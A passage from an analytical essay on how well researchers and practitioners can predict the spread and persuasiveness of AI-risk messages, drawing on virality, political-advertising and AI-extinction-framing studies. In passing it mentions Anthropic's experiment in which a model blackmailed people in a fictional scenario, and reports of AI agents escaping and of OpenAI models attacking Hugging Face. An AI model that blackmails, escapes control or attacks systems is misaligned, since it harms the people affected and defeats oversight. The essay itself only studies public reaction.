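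Anthropic's researchers apparently wanted a strong reaction. Willison (2026) quotes a member of the company's alignment-science team, who told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point was to have results "visceral enough to land with people", especially policymakers. If the team was thinking this way before the study, it correctly forecast the reaction and chose an experiment to suit that forecast. But the quotation appeared about nine months after the study, and it doesn't show whether anyone expected headlines to leave out the fictional setting.

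The artificial setup also gave critics an easy objection. David Sacks said in Fox Business' *Expert rips 'irresponsible' AI study over blackmail scenarios* that the researchers had to "iterate on the prompt over 200 times" to get the behaviour they wanted. The Next Web (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had made clear in the paper, its appendix and the published code that the simulation was deliberately constrained.

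YouTube creator Drew Spartz found that changing one word in a video's title greatly increased its audience. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, his video about the blackmail experiment flopped at first. He then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", because of a detail he had found deep in the paper, and the video reached 10 million views.

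This doesn't contradict the British data, which measured whether journalists wrote a story, not how many people clicked on it. The title change also wasn't a controlled test, because no copy of the video kept the old title. A video creator can keep changing a title until one works, while a press office normally sends out a release once.

### The same songs in separate worlds

Nobody can publish the same paper several times in identical circumstances and compare the results, but Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) did something close to this with pop songs in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. They recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, and let them listen to, rate and download any of 48 songs by unknown bands.

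The researchers randomly assigned some participants to a group that saw only the names of the bands and songs, and they used a song's popularity in this group as the measure of its quality. They divided the other participants among eight separate "worlds", where people could also see how often earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. Every world started with zero downloads.

The same songs did not win in all eight worlds, so quality did not decide everything. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Showing download counts also made popular songs more popular and unpopular songs less popular. In a second experiment, the researchers listed the songs in order of popularity, which made the counts more influential. Success then became more unequal and harder to predict.

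The best songs' share of downloads was the hardest to predict. If research papers behave the same way, a forecaster could be fairly confident that a striking paper will get attention, but couldn't say whether it will get a little more than usual or fifty times more. Salganik and colleagues concluded that experts fail to pick hits because people copy one another, not because the experts are incompetent. They also noted that agreement within one world makes its hits look predictable afterwards, which would strengthen the hindsight bias described earlier.

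Songs on a small website are very different from research on AI risk. The participants couldn't talk to each other, and no critics or advertisers took part. The researchers expected social influence to be stronger outside the laboratory, which would make success there even less predictable. *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends* (Epstein, Groh and colleagues, 2021) adapted the design to AI-generated pictures of hybrid animals and, as the title indicates, also found that local trends formed.

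*On the Optimality and Predictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence* (2015) offers a partial objection. In its mathematical model, a website that ranks products by quality rather than popularity becomes entirely predictable, even though people still influence one another. This suggests that predictability depends heavily on how a platform decides what to show. The result is little help in forecasting how far a post on X will spread, because outsiders don't control the ranking and the company keeps changing it.

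### Forecasting a post before it goes out

Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, tested how much a forecaster with very good data could predict. They tried to predict how many retweets each of 852 million tweets would get. The tweets were from February 2015 and linked to popular English-language websites. They trained their models on the first three weeks of the month and tested them on the last week.

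They measured accuracy with R², which works like the skill score introduced earlier, except that the reference forecast is always the mean. A perfect model scores 1. Information about the content, such as its topic, the website and the time of posting, gave an R² close to zero. Adding the same link's past success still left it below 0.05. Basic facts about the person posting, such as the number of followers, raised it to almost 0.2. That person's average retweets on earlier posts predicted almost as well alone as everything else combined, and adding this average raised R² to 0.42, or 0.48 for tweets with complete data.

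Even the best model therefore left more than half of the variation unexplained. Martin and colleagues suspect that much of the rest is luck, because adding more information barely improved the predictions. They also simulated a network of 7 million accounts in which the forecaster could know everything relevant beforehand. Predictions in the simulation could be highly accurate, but accuracy fell sharply if posts differed somewhat in appeal or if the forecaster's estimates of that appeal were slightly wrong.

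This isn't proof that nobody can do better. The models knew the general topic of an article but almost nothing about its argument or how surprising it was, and today's language models can read the whole text. Recent attempts still show familiar difficulties, although they are small:

- *The Single-File Test* (2026) used a small statistical model to predict how many impressions posts on X would get in 24 hours, from information available beforehand. It did poorly, and neither the day of the week nor the time of posting helped reliably.
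- *Predicting Post Virality with Temporal Cross-Attention over Trend Signals* (2026) compared Reddit posts with trending topics. The hits that its model found hardest to spot had spread through a community's own humour, personal relatability or outrage.
- *Fractional physics-informed neural networks to model social media virality* (2026) modelled the shape of a post's growth on X without trying to predict its final size. Its estimates hold only for November 2025 to January 2026, because any change to X's algorithm could alter the pattern.

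The best available predictor of how far a post on AI risk will spread is probably how far posts from the same account usually spread. This rule would have greatly underestimated the reach of Jacob Coxon's resignation thread, because he had almost no public profile before it.

### Choosing between two wordings

Researchers can change the wording of a post more easily than the size of their following. Tan, Lee and Pang (2014), in *The effect of wording on message propagation*, isolated the effect of wording by finding pairs of tweets in which the same person linked to the same page in different words. They kept only pairs posted within 12 hours of each other, from accounts with more than 5,000 followers.

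They showed 100 of these pairs to 106 people and asked which tweet others would be more likely to share. The average participant was right 61.3 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. One person got 85 percent of 20 pairs right. If everybody had a 61 percent chance on each pair, about 2 percent of people would do that well by luck, so one such score among 106 people is little evidence of talent.

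Groups did better than individuals. Each pair had 39 judgments, and the majority choice was correct 73 percent of the time. When at least 80 percent of the judges agreed, the majority was right more than 90 percent of the time, but they agreed that strongly on fewer than a third of the pairs. Tan and colleagues' algorithm scored 65.6 percent on a separate set of tweets, which is better than the average person but probably worse than the majority choice. Tweets that asked people to share them tended to be shared more, as did longer and more informative ones.

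All these scores probably overstate how accurate predictions would be in everyday use, because the researchers discarded pairs with similar wording and kept only those with the largest differences in retweets, which are presumably easier to judge. Still, asking a few dozen people to choose between two versions is cheap, and it was more accurate than one person's instinct. It shows which version is likely to spread further, but not how far it will spread or whether either version persuades anyone.

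### Why averages mislead

The tweets that Martin and colleagues studied averaged about 2.1 retweets each, yet fewer than 3 percent reached ten. A few very large successes pull the mean far above the typical result. In *Can Cascades be Predicted?*, Cheng, Adamic and colleagues (2014) examined 150,572 Facebook photos that people had reshared at least five times. The median photo had 10 reshares and the mean was about 61.

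Cheng and colleagues found that the sizes of large cascades roughly follow a power law. For a cascade that has already reached size k, the chance that it will reach a larger size x is approximately

(k / x)^(α − 1)

They estimated the exponent, α, at between 2.1 and 2.2. Rounding it to 2 for simplicity gives a cascade a one in two chance of doubling, a one in ten chance of growing tenfold and a one in a hundred chance of growing a hundredfold. Large cascades are rare, but much more common than they would be if sizes followed a bell curve. At an exponent of exactly 2, the distribution has no finite mean, so the average tends to keep rising as larger samples include bigger outliers.

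The three resignation posts that Lichtenberg compared had a mean of at least 36 million views, but Coxon's had far more than that and the other two had far fewer. A nonprofit that plans for the mean will usually be disappointed, but if it plans for the median, it will be unprepared when a post spreads widely.

Forecasting several thresholds is more useful than forecasting a single number. A researcher might give her thread a 50 percent chance of reaching 5,000 views, a 5 percent chance of 100,000 and a 0.5 percent chance of 1 million. She can score each forecast with the Brier rule, although she would need hundreds of threads to check the 0.5 percent estimate.

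### Why forecasts improve after the first hours

Predicting how far a post will spread gets much easier once it has started spreading. Cheng and colleagues used the first five reshares of each photo to predict whether it would reach ten. About half the photos did, so guessing would have been right about half the time, while their model was right 79.5 percent of the time. Its accuracy rose to 92.6 percent when they compared only the most successful quarter of photos with the least successful quarter.

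The speed of the early reshares contributed most to the accuracy of the predictions. A model using only timing was right 78 percent of the time, while one using only the photo and its caption was right 55.8 percent of the time. Accuracy also improved as a photo gathered more reshares. It was easier to predict whether a photo with 25 reshares would reach 50 than whether one with 5 would reach 10.

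Cheng and colleagues also followed separate cascades of the same photo. As with the songs, identical material spread much further in some cases than in others. But after seeing the start of each cascade, the researchers could predict fairly well which would become the largest. Chance matters most at the beginning, and a forecaster who waits can see its effect. Early success also brings in more viewers, which tends to produce further success.

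Martin and colleagues call this approach "peeking" and distinguish it from true advance prediction. Peeking uses a post's popularity today to predict its popularity tomorrow. Because the post is already out, peeking can't help anyone decide what to write and shouldn't count as skill in forecasting reactions. Doubling is also a modest target, since a model that can predict whether five reshares will become ten might not be able to predict whether a thousand will become a million.

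Early signs still help in deciding whether to cancel a holiday or find someone to answer the phones. For AI research, they usually appear on X. Axios' *Elon Musk's X is the AI community group chat* reports that people in the field debate papers and news there before other media catch up. But those people are a tiny share of X's users. The signs can also come late, as they would have for Coxon, whose thread spread mainly on its first day.

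### Paying for an audience

Organizations that can't predict whether their own posts will spread can pay somebody who already has an audience. ControlAI, a British nonprofit that warns about superintelligent AI, has done this. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that all the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026 had drawn just over 8,000 views in total. One paid collaboration with a YouTube creator drew 1.6 million, and an episode of the science programme SciShow that ControlAI sponsored drew 1.8 million.

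Martin and colleagues' results help to explain the difference. An account's past success was by far their best predictor, and a sponsor pays a creator who has already succeeded. Sponsorship should also make the outcome easier to forecast, because the sponsor can look up how many views the creator's recent videos got, while a small channel hoping for a hit has no comparable record.

The two videos may not be typical of paid collaborations, since the article doesn't mention any that did badly. It also gives no prices. The Future of Life Institute also pays for online content about AI safety. It has funded 30 projects, and its application form mentions a budget of $100,000 a month.

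A sponsor can pay for views of its message even if the presenter doesn't agree with it. Hank Green, whose programme ControlAI sponsored, told the newspaper that he leaned towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us". Interest in a trailer also doesn't reliably carry over to the film. The trailer for "The AI Doc" has had 5.8 million views on YouTube, but the film had less impact than its director expected.

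## Can experts tell in advance which message will persuade?

An organization deciding what to tell the public will usually ask somebody with experience. The best tests of whether such people can predict which message will persuade come from political campaigning, with a few from economics and public health. None of these tests used messages about AI risk.

### 172 political messages

*Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public* (Broockman, Kalla and colleagues, 2024) compared people's predictions of how persuasive messages would be with the messages' actual effects. The messages were 172 short texts that campaigners had used to support or oppose 21 policies, taken from sources such as voter guides and politicians' social media accounts. The policies included legalizing marijuana, cancelling student debt and increasing border security (Yale University, *Political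 pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade*, 2024).

Cosmos' *No-one is good at judging spin* reprints two of the messages on marijuana. In one, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, warned that legalization would increase drug-related crime. In the other, the Marijuana Policy Project, which campaigns for legalization, argued that governments could put the money to better use, such as testing rape kits and treating addiction. Both messages are competent, and it isn't obvious which would persuade more people.

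To measure the effects, the researchers randomly assigned 23,167 people to read either messages about three issues or no messages. They then compared the opinions of each message's readers with those of the people who read none.

The researchers then asked 1,524 political practitioners from campaigns, polling firms and advocacy groups to predict how well the messages had worked. Of these, 91 percent had helped to develop messages, and 65 percent had spent more than a decade in politics. Only 11 percent were Republicans, so the results are weaker evidence about Republican strategists. The practitioners made about 15 predictions each, and 21,247 members of the public made about three each.

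Practitioners and members of the public both did "barely better than chance" at predicting which messages would persuade. The public overestimated how many minds the messages would change, while practitioners estimated the typical effect more accurately. Once Broockman and colleagues allowed for that difference, practitioners were not meaningfully more accurate than the public. Highly experienced practitioners and those who called themselves experts on an issue did no better than other practitioners.

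A researcher with two drafts of a summary would like to know how often such a person would pick the more persuasive one. The answer depends on the correlation, r, between the predictions and the true effects, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. If both follow bell curves, the chance of picking the better draft is

½ + arcsin(r) / π

with the arcsine in radians. A correlation of 0.1 gives 53 percent and a correlation of 0.2 gives 56 percent, compared with 50 percent for a coin. These correlations are illustrations, but "barely better than chance" presumably means something in that region. At 53 percent, a practitioner would need to make about 1,000 such choices, and learn the result of each, before her record clearly differed from a coin's.

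Few practitioners get nearly that much feedback. Grow Progress' *How Well Do Political Practitioners Actually Persuade the Public?*, a blog post from a company with an interest in message testing, reports that only 53 percent of those in the study said they often used rigorous tests. But differences in the information practitioners had did not meaningfully explain who was accurate either.

### 617 advertisements

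Practitioners might do better by relying less on instinct and more on an established theory of persuasion. In *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024) tested many such theories with data from Swayable, a company that tests advertisements for political campaigns. They analysed 146 experiments on 617 video advertisements, which 51 campaigns had commissioned for the 2018 and 2020 US elections. More than 500,000 people took part.

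In each experiment, some people watched an advertisement and others watched an unrelated public service announcement, such as one about texting while driving. Both groups then rated how likely they were to vote for a candidate. The researchers had access to every relevant experiment, so campaigns couldn't hide their failures. All the advertisements supported Democrats or attacked Republicans.

The table gives the results on a scale from 0 to 100. The last column shows how much the advertisements' true effects differed, excluding the variation that comes from testing each one on a limited number of people. The 2018 figure of 1.4 comes from *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, which corrects the 1.5 in the article's text.

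| Elections | Average effect on vote choice | Standard deviation of true effects |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2.3 points | 1.4 points |
| 2020, below the presidency | 1.2 points | 0.5 points |
| 2020, presidential | 0.8 points | 0.3 points |

The differences in persuasiveness between advertisements are small in absolute terms but large relative to the average effect. The standard deviation was, on average, about half the mean effect, so an advertisement could easily be 50 percent more or less persuasive than a typical one.

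A campaign would therefore gain a good deal from knowing which advertisements were more persuasive. If effects follow a bell curve, someone who could always pick the better of two random advertisements would choose ones that were, on average, about 29 percent more persuasive than the mean. Someone whose predictions had a correlation of 0.1 with the actual effects would gain only about 3 percent.

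To test the theories, Hewitt and colleagues had student assistants rate each advertisement on features that academics or campaigners consider important, including its tone, the emotion it tried to arouse, who delivered the message and whether it cited facts. They then checked whether each feature predicted persuasiveness in different elections. Only one of 39 such comparisons gave a consistent and statistically significant result. "Pushy" advertisements, which told viewers bluntly what to do or think, made people like the candidate more in both sets of 2020 races. But pushiness did not consistently predict vote choice, and the assistants often disagreed about which advertisements were pushy.

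Other features helped advertisements in one election but not in the next. Advertisements about policy issues had an advantage in 2018 but not in 2020, according to *Deep data—and big money—are driving a new era in political advertising* (Lempinen, 2024). Broockman told Lempinen that there is no general answer to what works, because "the answer basically changes all the time".

The theories had some value within a single election. Together, the main features explained between 0 and 39 percent of the variation in effects on vote choice, depending on the election. But the researchers calculated those percentages after seeing the results. A campaigner who applied the 2018 pattern in 2020 would have expected too much from issue advertisements.

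People who warn about dangers often believe that fear moves people to act. Madalina Vlasceanu, who studies climate action at Stanford, told The Stanford Daily (*Collective climate action is driven by positive messaging, Stanford research finds*, 2026) that she and many others had long assumed this. Her team's tests did not support the assumption for collective action. AI risk researchers who assume the same may be right about AI, but the climate researchers' confidence was not a reliable sign that their assumption was correct.

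### What academics can predict

Academics have a somewhat better record at predicting experiments. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2018) asked academic experts and non-experts to forecast how hard people would work at a simple task under 15 conditions. Some varied the pay per unit of work, and others used psychological incentives. The experts' average forecast was close to the actual results, and as a group they were more accurate than the non-experts.

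But the experts were no better than non-experts at ranking the 15 conditions. Similarly, practitioners judging the political messages had a more realistic idea of how large effects tend to be but could not tell which messages had the largest ones. A researcher choosing between two drafts needs to know which will have the larger effect. Academic rank and number of citations didn't predict accuracy either, so she would gain little by asking the most eminent person she knows.

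Knowing the typical size of an effect is still useful, but it may not take an expert. In *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022), 90 practitioners from behavioural science companies predicted how much each of 53 schemes would increase visits to a chain of gyms. Their predictions were no more accurate than a rule that predicted no effect for every scheme. Anyone who forecasts the persuasive effect of an AI risk message should therefore check whether her forecasts are more accurate than always predicting zero.

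Experts did better in a study of public health messages. For *Politicizing mask-wearing*, 1,034 academics, practitioners and laypeople predicted how well seven messages would encourage Americans to wear masks. Their predictions were correlated with the results, and academics and practitioners were both more accurate than laypeople. Yet all three groups expected larger effects than the researchers found. Predictions about Democrats were further off, partly because the messages had little effect on them.

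Experts who can predict the results of one experiment may not be able to predict the results of variations on it. In later work, DellaVigna and Pope changed who took part and replaced a button-pushing task with a coding exercise, and the results stayed similar. Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, described this work under a headline about why experts are often bad at predicting test results.

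### Averaging several forecasts

The most useful finding in DellaVigna and Pope is about groups. The experts' average forecast was more accurate than 96 percent of the individual forecasts. The reason is partly arithmetic, because for any set of forecasts

squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the forecasts

Suppose three colleagues predict that a video will raise concern about AI by 1, 5 and 6 points, and the true effect is 3 points. Their squared errors are 4, 4 and 9, which average 5.67. Their average forecast is 4 points, which has a squared error of 1, lower than any of the three individual errors. That error equals the average squared error (5.67) minus the variance of the forecasts (4.67).

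Averaging removes more of the forecasters' error when they disagree more, but it can't remove an error they all share. If everyone in an office overestimates how many minds a video will change, as all three groups did with the mask messages, their average will also be too high.

Political practitioners disagree a lot about which messages will persuade. In *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, Stafford summarizes an interview with Broockman and writes that the experts weren't consistent with one another, so they didn't even share a mistaken conventional wisdom. Averaging their predictions could therefore help, if each of them knows a little.

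For example, if 20 practitioners each made predictions that had a correlation of 0.1 with the truth and 0.1 with each other's, their average would have a correlation of 0.26 with the truth. That is enough to pick the better of two messages about 58 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for one practitioner alone. Taking the majority's choice helped more in the earlier experiment on pairs of tweets, but those judges were predicting retweets and saw only pairs with large differences.

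An AI safety group can get most of this benefit with little effort. It should collect the forecasts separately, before anyone discusses the drafts, because people who hear a confident colleague first are likely to repeat that colleague's mistakes.

### Were the differences too small to see?

The experts may have failed because ranking these messages was close to impossible for anyone. In the 2020 presidential race, two randomly chosen advertisements would typically have differed in effect by about 0.4 points on a 100-point scale. A traditional focus group of 10 or 15 people could not detect a gap that small, and neither could a consultant who watched audiences for a whole career.

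This is a fair defence of the experts' intelligence, but it doesn't give anyone much reason to pay for their rankings. It also applies less well to 2018, when two advertisements typically differed by about 1.6 points and Hewitt and colleagues could firmly reject the possibility that all the advertisements were equally effective.

Differences in persuasiveness between messages are also smaller outside surveys, where people pay less attention and have time to forget. The researchers roughly estimate, and repeat in the errata, that effects in the field are about one hundredth as large. At that rate, choosing the better of two typical advertisements in the 2020 races below the presidency would have won roughly 50 extra supporters per million viewers.

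If AI risk messages differ as little as this, a researcher choosing between two honest wordings should pick the more accurate one, because it would be at worst slightly less persuasive. A national campaign with a large budget would have more reason to care about small differences, and could test both versions. Larger choices, such as whether to mention extinction, might matter more than wording. A later section covers experiments on these choices.

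### Can experts at least prevent disasters?

Campaigners had already chosen to use all 172 political messages, so the studies tested only whether experts could rank competent messages. Spotting terrible drafts may be a large part of what clients pay experts for, and the studies did not test it.

Practitioners could be quite good at predicting which message will persuade and still do little better than chance in the study. If their ratings had a correlation of 0.5 with the true effects across all possible drafts, they would pick the better of two random drafts 67 percent of the time. But organizations may publish only the drafts that practitioners rate highly, and the ratings of those drafts will vary less. If they vary only 30 percent as much, the correlation among published messages falls to 0.17, and practitioners pick the better of two just 55 percent of the time.

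The advertising data fit this explanation but don't prove it. If the true effects followed bell curves, about 5 percent of the 2018 advertisements and fewer than 1 percent of the 2020 advertisements reduced support for the candidate they were meant to help. Either the campaigns had screened out harmful advertisements or such advertisements are rare to begin with. Researchers would have to test the rejected drafts too to find out which explanation is right.

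AI risk researchers often write their own summaries and threads without professional screening, so their drafts probably include more bad messages than the final set a political campaign selects. That makes an experienced press officer more useful to them than the political results suggest. It is probably better to ask her "What could go wrong with this?" than "Which of these is best?", although nobody has tested how well press officers answer the first question. The surveys measured opinions straight after people saw a message, so they couldn't detect whether a phrase that persuaded readers at first would be mocked by critics a month later.

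### Is AI risk too new for these results to apply?

Most American voters had heard arguments about marijuana and border security for years. A message about AI might tell them something new, and there is some evidence that this matters. In August 2024, Broockman and Kalla, in *What’s better than calling Trump weird?*, described a test of 76 video advertisements on more than 100,000 Americans. Advertisements praising Kamala Harris, whom voters knew less about, increased support for her. Attacks on Donald Trump did not, and the two researchers had found much the same pattern in 2020. (They ran the survey as advisers to Democratic consultants, and friends of theirs made the advertisements.)

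They concluded that the best way to change people's minds is often to tell them something they don't know. This appears to conflict with the results from the 617 advertisements, where including a new fact did not reliably predict success. Both findings could be true if novelty helps a campaigner choose a subject but doesn't help much in choosing between two advertisements about it. If the rule applies to AI risk, describing a specific incident that few people have heard of should work better than repeating that AI is dangerous, since most Americans already think that it is developing too fast.

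Novelty may also make effects larger and more varied, which would give forecasters larger differences between messages to predict. The 2018 advertisements, many of them for candidates less familiar than Trump or Biden, had larger and more varied effects than the advertisements from the 2020 presidential race. But the elections also differed in other ways, including the issues, so familiarity may not be the reason.

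People had trouble judging messages about COVID-19 in early 2020, when the pandemic was newer to the public than AI risk is now. In *The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors*, participants rated how persuasive they found many short messages, and several scored higher than a control message. The researchers then tested whether four messages made people more willing to follow public health guidelines. All four worked better than no message in one study, but across three studies none consistently beat a standard public health message.

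One message, an appeal to reciprocity, had seemed to do better than the standard message. When the researchers repeated the study about two weeks later under nearly identical conditions, they found no significant advantage. They suggest that the first result may have been a false positive, or that Americans' views of the pandemic had hardened in the meantime. Opinions about AI may have changed in a similar way since 2023, so lessons learned then about what persuades people could be out of date.

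## What happened when claims about AI risk messages were tested?

People who argue about how to present AI risk often make confident predictions about how audiences will react. Some predict that talk of extinction will distract people from present harms, and others that people won't act on a danger they can't picture. Researchers have tested several such predictions, mostly in online surveys of Americans, but the tests vary greatly in quality.

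### Does talk of extinction distract people from present harms?

Critics of the AI risk field often claimed in mid-2023, after the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, that talk of extinction distracts people from AI's present harms. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to such critics, quotes a Nature editorial that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". If the critics were right, people who hear about extinction risk from AI should worry less about biased algorithms, misinformation and lost jobs.

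Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. They ran the first in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third in June with 4,800 Americans.

In each experiment, one group read five news headlines, with their opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the style the same across groups. Depending on the experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each outcome was within ten years, or how large each outcome's impact would be.

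The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The next table shows the effect of the same headlines on ratings of immediate harms, compared with the control group. A negative number would support the distraction claim.

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Change | Adjusted p-value |
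|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, 1 to 5 | First | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| Capability, 1 to 5 | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability, 1 to 10 | Third | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood, 1 to 10 | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood, 1 to 10 | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact, 1 to 10 | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact, 1 to 10 | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so the p-values need adjusting. At the usual 5 percent threshold, three or four would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

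Only one of the seven changes supports the distraction claim. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after adjustment. The third experiment deserves more weight because it had more participants, and each of them rated every statement instead of one picked at random. It found a small increase that could easily be due to chance.

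*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong post, also overstates the evidence, but in the opposite direction, by claiming the results show that extinction warnings clearly increase concern about immediate risks. Six of the seven changes are positive, but only the one from the first experiment is statistically significant after adjustment.

The same post quotes Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist and prominent critic of AI hype, who wrote that he had been wrong about distraction and had changed his mind more than a year before the paper appeared. He distinguished between the opinions of individuals, which Hoes and Gilardi measured, and the coalitions of advocates who influence policy. He thought distraction had not happened among the coalitions either, because people working on AI safety and AI ethics had often benefited from each other's efforts since President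 Biden's 2023 executive order.

Surveys of headline readers can't settle the question about coalitions, because a respondent can be very worried about every risk at once, but a legislature has limited time and a foundation has a limited budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people talk about AI, accepts the result for individuals but considers the effects on funding and regulation an open question. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) suggests that some distraction is possible when a warning is very abstract, concerns only future systems and openly plays down current harms. An experiment with such headlines might produce a different result.

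A commenter on the LessWrong post pointed out that talk of immediate harms could still reduce concern about extinction. Hoes and Gilardi's data are public and include a group that read only about immediate harms, so anyone could check this.

### Do extinction warnings fail to mobilize people?

A second prediction comes from people who take the danger seriously. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that warnings about extinction get attention but don't lead people to act. They give three psychological reasons: people defend themselves against reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage poorly with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. They expected most of the public to dismiss a message as stark as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies".

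In October 2025 they tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans. There were three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions. A question showed four of the messages, picked at random, and the person chose the most and the least compelling. Everyone therefore saw each message about three times. This method is called maximum difference scaling, and its simplest score is

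score = (times chosen as most compelling − times chosen as least compelling) / times shown

A message that people picked as the best 35 times and the worst 15 times in 100 showings would score 0.2.

Messages about jobs scored best, and those about children also did very well, while those about existential risk scored worst. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, although it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. The three messages about children got more consistent scores than those on any other theme, so the exact wording seems to have mattered less there. One message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real, lowered the average for mental health, which would otherwise have been about zero. Each theme had only three messages, so one that scores badly can make the whole theme look unpopular.

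The method ranks messages but can't show whether any of them works. Every question produces one "most" and one "least", so the scores of all 18 messages must average about zero. Even if all 18 would have led people to sign petitions, some theme would still have come last. The survey also had no control group that saw no messages, and participants only had to answer questions.

Focus groups from the same research raise doubts about whether jobs, the theme rated most compelling, would lead people to write to their representatives. Participants cared a great deal about jobs, but they rarely connected the threat to politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

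Extinction warnings looked better in an experiment with a control group. Johanna, then a master's student at Oxford, randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read one of three articles about catastrophic AI risk or to join a control group. One article was frightening, another was hopeful about solutions, and the third moved from fear to hope.

The frightening article raised perceived risk the most. Nine percent of its readers called the existential risk "extremely high," compared with 2 percent of the control group. The frightening article also had the strongest effect on support for a six-month pause in some AI development. All three articles increased support for a federal AI regulator, with no significant difference between them. Readers of the frightening and the hopeful articles were slightly more likely than the control group to say they would look for more information and start conversations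 about AI risk.

Extinction messages could therefore work better than no message and still work worse than messages about jobs. Johanna's experiment also has limits. It used only one article for each tone, so something other than tone may explain the differences. She also wrote that she had tested too many things without firm hypotheses. And people who say they intend to start a conversation often don't start one.

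### Did September 2026 prove this wrong?

When Jacob Coxon resigned, a stark warning about extinction got 169 million views in five days. This doesn't refute Trippenbach and colleagues, who had expected bold messages to catch the public's attention but predicted that people would then do little.

The best evidence on what people did comes from PauseAI, a network of groups that campaigns to halt development of the most advanced AI systems. According to Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*, a republished newspaper report, the number of new PauseAI volunteers per week doubled to about 100 after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. It reached 681 in the week of Coxon's warning, roughly 14 times the rate before the attack.

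The extinction warning brought in far more volunteers than the concrete incident did, the opposite of what Trippenbach and colleagues would have predicted. But PauseAI attracts people who already fear extinction, and the incident had prepared them for the warning. A charity concerned with children and chatbots might have gained the most volunteers in a different week.

The absolute numbers are small. PauseAI gained one volunteer for about every 250,000 views of Coxon's thread. Other measures give a similar impression:

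- PauseAI (2026) called a London march of just over 300 people in February the largest protest ever held specifically about AI.
- Pull the Plug, a British group that disrupts industry events, had about 300 members in the autumn.
- Care2's *AI Insiders Put the Odds of Human Extinction at 10 Percent*, a petition that used the warning to demand federal legislation, had 29,455 signatures by late October.

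Hindustan Times' *America's great AI freakout has begun* described two parents who approached Representative Josh Gottheimer at his daughter's field hockey game to ask, "What is going on?"

By comparison, local fights over data centres and worries about electricity bills and jobs seem to have moved many more people to act. These are the kind of everyday concerns Trippenbach and colleagues recommended.

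Public opinion moved less than the amount of news might suggest. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reported a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 people that ended on 20 September. The poll found that 69 percent of Americans had followed the news about companies calling for a slowdown. It also found that 39 percent thought AI was having a negative impact on society, compared with 36 percent in August. In a poll of this size, chance alone could produce that difference.

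Many other polls that month found high levels of concern, but a single poll can't show what caused it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73 percent of Americans concerned about a potential threat to human survival. In a Politico poll described in The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 48 percent wanted to pause AI development to reduce the risks. Coxon's resignation may not explain these figures. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reported that 68 percent of likely voters supported a pause and a ban on superintelligence in a survey published the day after he resigned, so most of the interviews, and probably all of them, must have taken place before anyone had heard of him.

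Comparisons over several years show larger changes, but only in some groups. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of American liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in 2026. Among conservatives, it went from 45 percent to 44 percent over the same period. A forecast of a general rise in concern would have been wrong about conservatives.

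The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that works to raise awareness of threats to humanity, has the longest series of results. It asks about 300 Americans to list three events that could cause human extinction within a century, and counts how many mention AI or something similar without prompting. Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* gives these results:

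| Survey | Share who mentioned AI |
|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% |
| April 2023 | 12% |
| April 2024 | 15% |
| December 2025 | 24% |
| 2026 | 34% |

The latest rise is larger than sampling error would normally produce, but it happened over a period that included months of news about escaped AI agents as well as the resignation. The group warns that the 34 percent figure isn't very meaningful by itself, because some participants give careless or contradictory answers. Its earlier studies found that people aware of the risk often supported strict measures such as a government-mandated pause. People who already distrust technology companies may be quicker to notice the warnings, so this doesn't show that awareness causes support.

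### Do people listen to executives and experts?

Campaigners who want to make extinction sound plausible often point out that the people building AI also worry about it. The Center for AI Safety's statement relied on this point by including signatures from the heads of three leading laboratories.

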